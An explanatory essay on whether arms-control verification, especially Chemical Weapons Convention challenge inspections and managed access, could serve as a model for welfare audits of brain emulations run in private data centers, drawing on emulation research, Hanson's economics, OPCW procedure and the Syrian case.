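# Arms-Control Inspections as a Model for Welfare Audits of Brain Emulations

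## What is an emulation welfare audit, and why would it need to enter private data centers?

An emulation welfare audit would be an outside check on whether a company treats the brain emulations it runs as the applicable rules require. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behavior and, on some views, its experience. Nobody has built one of a human being, and no treaty or inspectorate covers them. Economists and philosophers have asked what would happen if emulations became cheap, and the best-developed answer is that companies would put them to work on privately owned computers. Someone would then have to check on the emulations' welfare. The company running them (the operator) could object that any adequate inspection would reveal its trade secrets.

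Weapons inspectors have heard that reply for decades. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency visit chemical plants and nuclear sites whose owners have real secrets, under procedures that governments negotiated to take those secrets into account. Nobody has tried such procedures in a data center that runs emulations. The argument for using them there is by analogy, and it depends first on what an emulation is and what an operator could do to one.

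### Scan, model, run

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes a description of brain emulation by Anders Sandberg, an early writer on its ethics. Making an emulation involves scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model faithful to its physiology, and running the model on suitable hardware. If the model is good enough, its inner workings cause its behavior in essentially the same way as the original brain's did.

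Present scanning methods destroy the brain. As Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers chemically fix the tissue after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometers thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from one image to the next, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. This map leaves out much of how the neurons behave, so modelers also need recordings from living brains to set the missing values. To run the model, a computer updates the state of every neuron in tiny time steps, while a real or virtual body supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

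Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none. Much of the moral worry about emulations rests on this inner likeness to a person, but that worry could be misplaced. Chomanski cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the brain's biological hardware, in which case a model of neurons and wiring might feel nothing. Legislators would have to write a welfare law before anyone settled that question.

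By the stricter standard, the field is still working on worms, fish larvae and flies. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no team had yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings covered about half the neurons of a tiny worm and about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest complete map, which covers the full brain and nervous system of a male fruit fly. Within days, people were running simulations of it at home. One setup, documented in *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), simulates all 166,700 neurons on a desktop PC, at 0.23 times the fly's natural speed on the main processor and 1.46 times on the graphics card.

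None of this amounts to an uploaded fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that the map gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits their exact strength, their delay and the electrical properties of the cells. Earlier that year, the company Eon Systems had seemed to claim, based on a video, that it had uploaded a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the brain model acted as a switch for walking and grooming routines already written into the virtual body. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) made the same point by experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They attached a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, trained a separate neural network to translate between the two, and got a highly realistic walk that was biologically meaningless.

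The nearest thing to a human-scale emulation is a 2024 run at Fudan University in China, which Schons (2026) describes in *Building Brains on a Computer*. It simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The researchers guessed the wiring by extrapolating from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a newer plan to use similar data, training an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Zanichelli and colleagues consider functional MRI, one of the project's two imaging methods, too coarse for emulation, so by their definition the result would presumably be a simulation.

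Schons optimistically estimates that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten this timeline much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue, though faster AI may prove him wrong. He also expects the first models to be generic, built from many people's data and without anyone's memories. The market for emulation labor that worries writers on emulation welfare would develop even later.

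### Why mistreatment might pay

The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest account of that market in *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that emulations are cheap to make and applies ordinary economics to the result. In his scenario, an operator can train one emulation for a job and copy it a million times, so only hardware limits the supply of labor. Wages then fall to within about a factor of four of what the hardware and utilities cost. The emulations work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day (a day as they experience it). Most are temporary copies, called spurs, which the operator creates at the start of a workday and ends or retires by its close. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he puts their typical speed at 1,000 times human speed.

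Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, reach a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. A copy of the newest edition can immediately replace a deleted digital mind, so economic pressure could favor deleting "obsolete" minds very often. Enormous numbers of psychologically adult minds might then be deleted when only hours or days old, though they could have lived much longer.

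Several ordinary software operations make this possible, and each gives the operator a power that no human employer has.

Copying lets an operator pay for training once and also choose which emulations to multiply. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book at Econlib (2016), objected that employers would mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Caplan was criticizing Hanson's forecast, but his point also raises a problem for welfare audits, because a workforce picked for never complaining will not complain to an inspector either.

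How long a delay lasts for an emulation depends on how fast it runs. At 1,000 times human speed, a twelve-hour shift takes 43 seconds by the clock, and a weekend without supervision lasts about five and a half years for the emulation. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life brings, and the same reasoning should hold for suffering. Pausing has the opposite effect, since an emulation could be stopped for a decade between two sentences and not notice.

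Resetting may be the most troubling of these powers. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes. An operator with such archives could work an emulation to exhaustion, delete it, and restart from a rested copy, and no surviving copy would remember the exhaustion. Sandberg, again as Chomanski quotes him, notes that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter an emulation, or copy it without leaving a trace.

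Hanson is less gloomy. He says emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion or pain, and he thinks slavery would earn little, because wages would already be so close to the cost of hardware that withholding them would save almost nothing. This argument is sound about unpaid wages, but it leaves out the gain from denying workers rest, which saves hardware time, the main expense. He adds that an emulation would see the end of a short-lived copy as a choice not to remember part of itself, rather than as a death, which assumes that the emulation really did choose. Caplan, in a second post at Econlib (2016), granted that conscious emulations would have lives that were hard, "if not hellish", but doubted that emulations would be conscious.

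### Four sample rules

Chomanski concludes that the danger lies less in creating a vulnerable being than in leaving others free to exploit it, which makes protection a matter of institutions. The simplest such institution is a welfare rule, a legal requirement on treatment. No legislature has passed one for emulations. Four invented examples are enough to show what an audit would have to check:

1. The rest rule: an operator may not run an emulation beyond a set amount of subjective time without rest.
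2. The pain rule: an operator may not induce pain.
3. The copying rule: an operator may not copy an emulation without its recorded consent.
4. The deletion rule: an operator may not delete an emulation without a review.

All four rules borrow from the way people protect workers, patients and research subjects. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that human norms will not always suit minds so different from ours, and the rest rule is an example. If the law counts clock hours, a fast emulation could legally work for subjective months without a break in one afternoon. If the law counts a pause as rest, the emulation gets no rest, because it doesn't experience the pause. Even a cap on subjective hours fails if the operator starts a fresh copy every morning, since no single copy reaches the limit. Only the deletion rule catches this, because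 it covers what happened to the previous day's copy. Because the rules depend on one another, an inspector who could check only one would learn little.

The copying rule also has a gap, because a generic emulation, the kind Schons expects first, would have no original person to give consent. The emulation itself would have to consent, and it could do so only after it was running.

### Why a rule without inspection is weak

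Suppose one country adopts the four rules and trusts its operators to comply. An emulation that works twelve subjective hours and then rests for twelve occupies hardware the whole time. Slowing it down while it rests does not save money, because Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so every subjective hour costs about the same. An operator who follows the rest rule therefore pays about twice as much per hour of work as one who never lets a copy rest. This is consistent with Hanson's estimate that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Where prices are already close to the cost of hardware, no honest operator could survive against such a rival. This is an inference from Hanson's numbers, and it assumes that customers cannot tell the difference or do not care.

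The same arithmetic applies across borders. An emulation is a file, and its customers reach it over a network, so the work can move to whichever country scrutinizes it least. Distance imposes some limits. Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometers of each other to hold a natural conversation. But a team that talks mostly among itself could move together, and Hanson expects operators to copy whole teams anyway. He writes that strong global coordination could limit the number of copies but would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Extending this point to rest, pain and deletion is again an inference, though a small one. The threat of relocation would also make governments slower to agree to inspections.

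Chomanski, by contrast, argues that a competitive system with many centers of authority is more likely to protect emulations than a single central one. Chomanski defines a being as less vulnerable when it can get what it needs from several independent parties instead of one. An emulation that could leave a bad operator for a better one would be safer, but the operator controls the hardware, the network connection and the emulation's memory of having asked to leave. Someone from outside would still have to confirm that the emulation could leave.

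Outside confirmation is difficult because an operator can cheat at two kinds of site. Arms-control practice distinguishes declared sites, which the state or the operator has reported to the inspectorate, from undeclared sites, which are all others. At a declared data center, inspectors would check whether the emulations on the operator's list are getting their rest. But the operator might comply there while running exhausted copies in a rented data center, recorded in its accounts as ordinary cloud computing.

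How easily an operator could hide such a hall depends on the hardware. Schons estimates that even a simplified human-scale model would need some 20,000 graphics processors, whose size and power use would make them hard to conceal. But a labor market in emulations presupposes that they have become much cheaper to run, and a model of the fly's nervous system already fits on a desktop PC.

### What the operator would want to hide

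An operator could offer to send its records and spare everyone the visit. It would also be the author of those records. Nor could inspectors simply talk to the emulations over a video link. Brunton and colleagues got a convincing fly out of a worm's wiring, and Carboncopies argues that the only way to validate an emulation is to look at its internal activity as well as its output. An auditor has the same difficulty. A cheerful worker on a screen might be a fresh copy, an edited one, or a puppet standing in for the emulation named on the list. To find out, somebody has to examine the machines and what is running on them, and that is where the operator keeps most of what it would rather not show:

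- Emulation software, the code that turns a scan into a working mind and keeps it stable.
- Brain scans. These would be very expensive to make, and anyone who held both a scan and the software could run the worker without paying for either.
- Performance tuning. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the choices involved: how long each time step lasts, how many bits store each number, how finely the model divides each neuron. Halving the time step typically doubles the computation. They expect operators to compete for the highest fidelity at the lowest cost, so these settings could decide who stays in business.
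- Customer work. An emulation that has spent a month on a client's merger carries the merger in its memory.
- Security arrangements. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind-theft, the stealing and running of a copy, as a route to torture and slavery. A leaked security plan would endanger them as well as their employer.

The emulation's own privacy is a sixth interest, often overlooked beside the operator's five. An emulation's stored state contains whatever the person remembers, including matters unrelated to the job, and an inspector with full access could read it or take a copy. The operator should not be able to waive the emulation's privacy to please an inspectorate, or invoke it on the emulation's supposed behalf to turn away an inspector the emulation would like to see.

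To check the four rules, inspectors need access to the items on this list. For the rest rule, they have to know how fast each emulation runs so they can convert clock time into subjective time. Dividing that speed by the amount of hardware in the room gives the operator's efficiency, which may be the figure its competitors would most like to have. For the pain rule, inspectors have to examine activity inside the model, which may expose how the software represents a brain. They also face the separate problem of what pain would look like there. Counting copies reveals how much work the operator has and may suggest for whom. Tracing deletions requires going through the backup systems, which are part of the security arrangements. Inspectors who see none of this cannot reach a finding, but operators will resist any access that shows how their systems work.

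## How does a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention work, and why has none been held?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 member states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely visit sites that members have declared. These visits would miss a hidden factory, so the negotiators added the challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects any site in a member state at short notice at another member state's request. A welfare inspectorate would need something similar to reach an operator's unreported data center. But the procedure is untested, because no state had requested a challenge inspection as of July 2025.

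The right to request a challenge inspection comes from Article IX of the treaty, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, gives the step-by-step rules. The US government publishes both texts on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

No challenge inspection has been held, so the nearest substitute for a real case is a workshop described by Tucker (2002) in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. There, 28 experts from eight countries talked through an inspection in an invented country, Erehwon. In the scenario, the United States suspects that a 700-acre chemical complex there is making weapons. Its evidence is a pediatrician's account of what a worker told her, an intercepted phone call about missing feedstock, and infrared images of unusual activity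 at night. Erehwon has declared none of the plants at the complex.

### The request and the Council's twelve hours

Article IX asks members to try talking first, but a state can request an inspection without doing so. A state that receives a question about its compliance has 10 days to answer, and a dissatisfied questioner can take the matter to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. Participants at the workshop thought many governments would take a request made without private consultations as a "slap in the face", but that consultations would also warn a violator to start removing evidence. They preferred talks for minor doubts and an immediate inspection request where the evidence pointed to something as serious as weapons production.

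The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The request gives the state to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry where the team will arrive, the size and type of the site, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also describe the concern, the treaty provisions involved, and the information behind the concern. The treaty sets no standard of evidence. In the workshop's reading, a "concern" is enough and the requesting state can keep its sources secret, so the pediatrician's hearsay would be sufficient.

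The requesting state can give the exact location after it files the request, as long as the Director-General can pass it to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team is due to land. The workshop advised requesting states to leave the location out of the request, because every Council member receives the request and news of it would probably leak.

Because a state could misuse such a loose right to harass a rival, the Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This requires the votes of three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote. An absent or excluded member therefore has the same effect as a vote for the inspection. Tucker notes that many of the representatives worked in Brussels and might not get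 instructions from their capitals in time. If the Council fails to meet, the inspection goes ahead.

The Director-General meanwhile picks a team from inspectors already on the OPCW's staff, excluding nationals of the two states concerned. The scenario called for a team of 30. The OPCW had no aircraft of its own, and the two daily flights to Erehwon had ten free seats each, so the team would have had to arrive in groups. The participants suggested first sending a small advance party, with enough people to watch every gate of the complex and one additional person.

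### Five days at the fence

The inspected state's deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry. For an undeclared site, the latest permitted times are:

| Hours after arrival | What must happen by then |
|---|---|
| 12 | The inspected state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The team reaches the perimeter and takes over the watch on the exits |
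| 108 | The inspectors get inside |

The perimeter is the outer boundary of the site, which the requesting state draws on a map. It must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. Any alternative the inspected state proposes must contain the whole requested area. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the law student Jonathan Greengarden supposes that Syria would have answered a request with a "much narrower" perimeter, but Part X would not have allowed one.

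A larger perimeter can still help a violator because it keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait and provides more places to hide whatever is removed from the suspect ones. The workshop called this a "needle in the haystack" problem. To limit it, the new line should stay close to the old one under Part X, for example by running at a short, uniform distance from it or by leaving part of it in view.

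If the two sides disagree, they can argue at the airport only until hour 24. The inspected state must then bring the team to its own proposed perimeter by hour 36, where they can keep arguing for up to 72 hours before that perimeter becomes final. This gives the 108-hour limit in the table, by which time the inspectors must have access inside the area originally requested. Stalling gives the state no right to keep them out, but with the minimum notice of 12 hours, it can have up to five days between learning the location and letting them in. The treaty also requires the state to provide access "as soon as possible", but Tucker records that the US Department of Defense regarded the full 108 hours as an absolute right, a reading that others disputed.

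Declared sites get less time. The inspected state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival, and for most types of site the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan are limited to three hours. That makes 39 hours from notice to entry. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the negotiators wanted challenge inspections of declared sites to give no more warning than routine ones, which give between 39 and 123 hours. Undeclared sites therefore get the longest delay, even though a violator is most likely to be hiding something there.

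A state could empty a building in five days, so Part X provides for monitoring of the exits. The inspected state begins the monitoring itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video, though Tucker writes that the OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". Once the inspectors arrive, they log and film the exits themselves. They can also sample air, soil and wastewater in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter, and inspect departing vehicles on terms they negotiate with the inspected state.

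The watch has large gaps. Inspectors may not search people, vehicles going in, or personal cars coming out. At a trial inspection of a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums. Vehicles can also leave unrecorded for a full day before the watch begins, because there is 12 hours' notice and recording doesn't have to start for another 12.

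At least some of this was deliberate. According to the American analysis, US negotiators insisted that the text refer to inspecting "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles" so that inspectors would have no right to examine each one. They were concerned about national security and the Fourth Amendment, the US constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The compromise is tolerable for chemical weapons because a production line is too large to remove in a car. But a car can carry documents, as the workshop pointed out, and it could also carry most of the evidence against an operator of emulations.

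### Eighty-four hours inside

The inspection may last 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to an extension. Sources describe the starting point differently. Under the treaty's own definitions, on the US site under *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the period begins when the inspected state gives the team access to the site and ends when the team leaves, not counting briefings before and after. Stalling at the perimeter therefore does not use up the inspectors' time. The difference from routine inspections, where the period begins when the team arrives at the site, looks intentional. Tucker calls the limit 84 hours of "elapsed clock time", which doesn't specify whether the wait at the perimeter counts, but presumably means that the clock runs day and night once the team is inside, rather than only while it is inspecting. At the slowest permitted pace, the team would finish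 about eight days after landing.

From this point the inspected state can ask for managed access, which lets it negotiate limits on what inspectors see but requires it to answer their concern by other means. Within those limits, the team decides how to use its time. The workshop expected inspectors to rotate through eight hours of inspecting, eight of reporting and support work, and eight of rest. Some would guard the gates, while others would interview managers or check purchase orders, log books and overtime sheets for anything that contradicted the official account of the plant.

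A challenge inspection team would be short of both time and skills. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyze on site at most two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples and one or two wastewater samples. To be sure of having results before it left, the team would have to take the samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ended. At a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75 percent of what they heard. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit forensic computing experts, so inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own knowledge allowed.

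An observer from the requesting state accompanies the team unless the inspected state refuses, in which case the final report must record the refusal. The observer can stay in touch with the requesting state's embassy and make recommendations, which the team is free to ignore. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees. It has some reason to limit access, because the observer works for the accuser and doesn't share the inspectors' duty to protect sensitive data. But too much caution can backfire. In a British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of secrets to collect, and the hosts confined him to a small room for the whole inspection. He called a press conference and announced that they were hiding something.

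The inspection team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end, and the final version is due within 30. The state can identify confidential information in the draft, unrelated to chemical weapons, that it wants kept within the OPCW. The final report must include the facts and an assessment of how much access and cooperation the inspectors got, so a state that obstructs them cannot count on a report saying only that they found nothing. Details about the alleged violation go into an appendix that stays at the OPCW.

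All member states receive the final report. The Executive Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty, whether the request fell within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. A state that abused this right may have to pay some of the inspection's cost. If the Council finds a violation, it can recommend measures to the Conference, the assembly of all member states.

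### What states have done instead

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* stated in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, the companion procedure for reported attacks, since the treaty took effect in 1997.

Members of the treaty have often accused each other of violating it. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but none of these accusations led to a request for a challenge inspection. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* condemned Russia's "habitual use of prohibited chemicals". It also raised reports of chemical weapon use in Sudan and called for the Sudanese government to publish the findings of its own investigation.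 In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General expressed great concern at the growing number of allegations and reminded members that his Secretariat could not open an investigation itself.

Instead, members have asked the OPCW for missions designed case by case. The OPCW lists operations in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Syria has provided the most experience. It joined the treaty in September 2013, during its civil war. A Council decision and a UN Security Council resolution from that month still require monthly reports, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In 2014 the OPCW added a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether attacks had taken place, but not who was responsible.

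These missions have established facts that a challenge inspection might not have, but they have been slow and have depended on the host country. In the Syrian town of Douma, for example, a chlorine attack killed about 43 people on April 7, 2018. The Fact-Finding Mission set out within days, but security problems kept it out of the town for almost a week after it arrived in Syria. It eventually concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine. By then the United States, Britain and France had bombed three sites they linked to the weapons program.

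Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead, because if they could aim missiles at particular buildings, they also knew enough to draw a perimeter. OPCW inspectors were already visiting one target, the Barzah research center, twice a year under a 2016 Council decision, and the last two visits had found no treaty violations. But Syria had more than five weeks to prepare for the first of them. It learned of the visit on January 19, 2017, postponed it on security grounds, and let the team in on February 25. The inspectors did not see every area, although the Council had demanded access to all buildings and rooms.

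On paper, a challenge inspection would have been much faster, but it is doubtful that Syria would have kept to the timetable, since it could have cited security again. Even if inspectors had got in, their visit might not have settled much. Finding a stock of sarin would prove a violation, because sarin has no use outside warfare. But chlorine has many ordinary uses and counts as a chemical weapon only if someone intends to use it as one, so inspectors would have needed evidence of intent, which is harder to find than the chemical itself.

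Inspections can be delayed even when the host is willing. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the fallen Assad government told the authorities about a location with undeclared items. The OPCW and Syria's new government agreed to postpone a visit because nobody could guarantee the team's safety, and it went ahead only after Syria sent the necessary information in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). In Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a speaker says that at least two of the sites the OPCW visited in 2025 might need declaring. The speaker also understood that further visits were on hold because of the conflict in the region.

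### Why nobody asks

The OPCW attributes the absence of challenge inspections to two things: negotiators designed the procedure for a different political environment, and members facing present-day threats have preferred tailored missions. This is a reasonable explanation for the years since 2013, when the Syrian mission began, but it does not explain the treaty's first sixteen years in force.

For that period, the better explanation is that requesting an inspection is politically damaging, a problem the workshop had already identified in 2002. The participants thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy, because no state would be insulted by a routine procedure. But after five years without any, they no longer felt they could call such inspections a normal part of the system. Each further year without a request makes the first one a more serious accusation. Some participants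 wanted to lower the threshold, but they expected many member states to object.

Tucker also mentions fear of retaliation and the need to protect intelligence sources. The two probably reinforce each other, because the governments best able to detect a hidden weapons plant are those with large intelligence services, and they tend to have military sites of their own that they would not want inspected. This is an inference, and no government has publicly given it as a reason. The danger of a retaliatory inspection may also be smaller than this suggests, since British officials concluded from their own trial inspections that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. Protecting sources looks like the harder problem, because keeping the information in a request vague protects the source but leaves inspectors with little idea where to look.

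Fear of an inconclusive result is the most persuasive explanation, because it applies even to an accuser who is right. The workshop expected that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of any building with filled munitions in it, since refusing entry would do less political damage than being caught. So the stronger the accuser's evidence, the less likely inspectors are to see the munitions. At best they would find what the participants called a "whiff of cordite", a set of anomalies that suggest a violation. An inspection could also fail because its mandate was too vague, or because the two sides never agreed on how much access was enough. Doubts would remain, but the accused could present the outcome as an acquittal. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official whom Greengarden quotes, likewise worried that if OPCW inspectors in Syria found nothing, Syria's ally Russia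 would use the result to discredit the organization.

Practical obstacles seem less important. By May 2025, 51 member states had not told the OPCW which points of entry its teams should use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. These gaps would slow an inspection, but they are unlikely to stop a government from requesting one.

### Does an unused right still deter?

Defenders of the procedure can reply that it can deter violations without being used, so the absence of requests might even be a sign of success. A government planning a secret weapons plant has to allow for the possibility that inspectors will arrive within days at a site it didn't choose, so it has to keep a cover story ready and limit what it stores in one place. The OPCW keeps that threat credible by training for such inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practiced complex scenarios in Slovakia with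 live chemical agents.

The record from Syria makes that hard to believe. Greengarden cites researchers who counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the Assad government. Some came before Syria joined the treaty, but the Douma attack came more than four years after. In 2025, Assad's former weapons experts revealed undeclared items, some of which the OPCW thought might count as chemical weapons. Syria is an imperfect test, because it was at war and had a powerful ally, and because challenge inspections exist mainly to uncover secret production and storage. Still, the Assad government was apparently hiding part of its program while it was a member of the treaty, and the possibility of a challenge inspection at any time does not seem to have worried it much.

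If the workshop was right that violators would rather refuse entry than admit inspectors, challenge inspections can deter them only as much as the penalty for refusing does. The nearest precedent, described by the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), is the Conference's decision in April 2021 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organization. The Conference acted under a treaty article that covers states which fail to correct a violation when asked. Syria remained a member with all its obligations, and it regained these rights in July 2026. A government prepared to gas its own citizens could tolerate that penalty, though it might matter more to a state that cared about its standing. A commercial operator that stood to lose its license or its customers would weigh refusal differently.

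The claim that the unused right still deters violators is therefore weak, though probably not empty. A violator can't be sure that no state will ever request an inspection, but after 28 years without a request it has good reason to expect that none will. The workshop's participants had reached a similar view after only five years. They called the first request "long overdue" and thought it would strengthen deterrence even if the inspectors found nothing conclusive. They also warned that an unfounded request could damage the treaty as much as having no challenge inspections at all.

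## What may a site hide under managed access, and what must it show instead?

Under managed access, an inspected state may hide anything unrelated to chemical weapons, provided it makes every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in some other way. It can clear desks, cover machines, turn off screens, restrict chemical tests, or open only some of the rooms. The treaty gives examples of what the state could offer in return but sets no minimum, and nobody at the site has the authority to rule that an effort fell short. An operator of emulations would ask for the same protections, so it matters how well managed access works for both sides. Practice inspections suggest that it protects secrets well, but there is much less evidence that it would expose a violator.

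### The bargain

Paragraphs 38 to 52 of Part X, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, set out the rules for managed access. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches, seizures and interference with property. It may protect national security, sensitive installations and confidential data, but it may not use these protections to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must try to show that any building, container or vehicle the inspectors could not fully examine is unrelated to the suspected violation. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, record only relevant facts, and discard anything found to be irrelevant.

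The US government's commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site shows that several of these terms are loose. A state needs a legitimate reason to protect something but does not have to give the reason. The treaty does not define "sensitive installation", so the state can read the phrase broadly. "Every reasonable effort" requires the state to try but not to succeed. A state could therefore close a room without saying why, try honestly but fail to show that it contains nothing prohibited, and still have complied with the treaty. An innocent company may need this much latitude, since it cannot always describe a secret without giving it away, but a guilty company would make the same claims.

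The two sides may also disagree about who has the final say over access. In a routine inspection, the inspectors have rights to interview staff, read records, request photographs and have samples taken. In a challenge inspection, according to the American analysis, each of these must be negotiated and requires the inspected state's agreement. According to the workshop that Tucker describes, however, the state can use a managed-access technique only if the inspectors agree. The treaty supports the American reading more than the workshop's, because it makes protective measures a right of the state, though it leaves the extent of access to negotiation. In practice the state controls access, and the inspectors' leverage is their final report, which has to assess the access they got.

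Negotiators saw less need to protect unrelated secrets in investigations of alleged chemical attacks, so OPCW inspectors may collect whatever samples they consider necessary in those cases. Some declared sites have a facility agreement, a contract that settles in advance what inspectors may see and do. Within its limits, inspectors have unimpeded access even in a challenge inspection, which avoids much of the argument during the inspection.

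### The listed measures

Part X lists the protective measures that the negotiating governments considered normal and reasonable, but a state may use others. Suppose inspectors suspect that a maker of farm chemicals is also producing nerve agent at its plant. The examples below are invented, except for the pilot plant, which comes from Tucker.

- The company can remove sensitive papers. It might lock away its customer contracts before the inspectors enter an office. If they ask where a raw material went, it could show them the purchase orders with the prices blacked out.
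- It can shroud equipment, for instance by draping a sheet over a new reactor whose design would interest a competitor. Part X suggests lifting part of the cover, which might be enough to show that no pipe runs from the reactor to a machine for filling shells.
- It can log off computers and turn off displays. Blank screens in the control room hide the temperatures and flow rates that make up the recipe. The inspectors can still follow the pipes, and the company could give them a log of the hours the plant ran.
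- It can limit sample analysis to the chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called Schedules, and the products they break down into. A test of the drains would then say nothing about an unpatented weedkiller.
- It can offer random selective access, in which inspectors examine a set number or percentage of the buildings or rooms.
- In exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector. Tucker's example is a pilot plant, a small production line for testing new processes. The team waits at the door while one member walks through to check that there are no weapons or prohibited activities. The rest have to rely on what that person noticed.

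Most of these measures work because a chemical plant is hard to disguise. Tanks, pipes and drains remain visible after staff remove the papers and turn off the screens. In a data center with the screens off, an inspector sees racks of computers but very little of what they are doing.

### How often would random selection miss?

Random selective access is the only measure on the list whose weakness anyone can calculate, although it sounds fair. In the workshop's scenario, inspectors want to search a three-story research laboratory in Erehwon. Officials say the building is used for confidential government work and allow the inspectors into only five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random by room number. All five are empty, dimly lit rooms with fume hoods. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a central hallway and asks to see it. The officials refuse because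 it was not selected in the draw.

Suppose that *b* of the 15 rooms contain evidence of a violation. The inspectors miss all of them only if all five of their rooms come from the 15 − *b* innocent ones. The chance of that is

C(15 − *b*, 5) / C(15, 5),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are 3,003 ways to choose five rooms from 15. If one room is bad, 2,002 of those choices avoid it, so the inspectors miss it two times in three. The table also shows what would happen if they could enter eight rooms.

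| Bad rooms | Chance of missing all of them, entering 5 of 15 | Entering 8 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 47% |
| 2 | 43% | 20% |
| 3 | 26% | 8% |
| 5 | 8% | 1% |

These figures overstate how well the procedure works. They hold only if inspectors recognize a bad room when they enter it, the draw is honest, and nobody moves anything once the numbers are known. In Erehwon, the state had days to empty the rooms before anyone drew a number.

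If there is only one bad room, the chance of missing it is the share of rooms the inspectors do not enter, however large the building is. In a 15-room building, they would have to enter 14 rooms to bring that chance below 10 percent. Random selection works much better when a violation is spread over many similar places. If a tenth of 150 storage bunkers held chemical shells, inspectors who opened a random third of the bunkers would miss every shell less than once in 500 tries. That fits the workshop's view that random selection is most effective where the spaces look identical from outside and serve the same purpose. The participants also saw a use for it in nuclear weapons plants, where touring every room would reveal too much about how the weapons are made.

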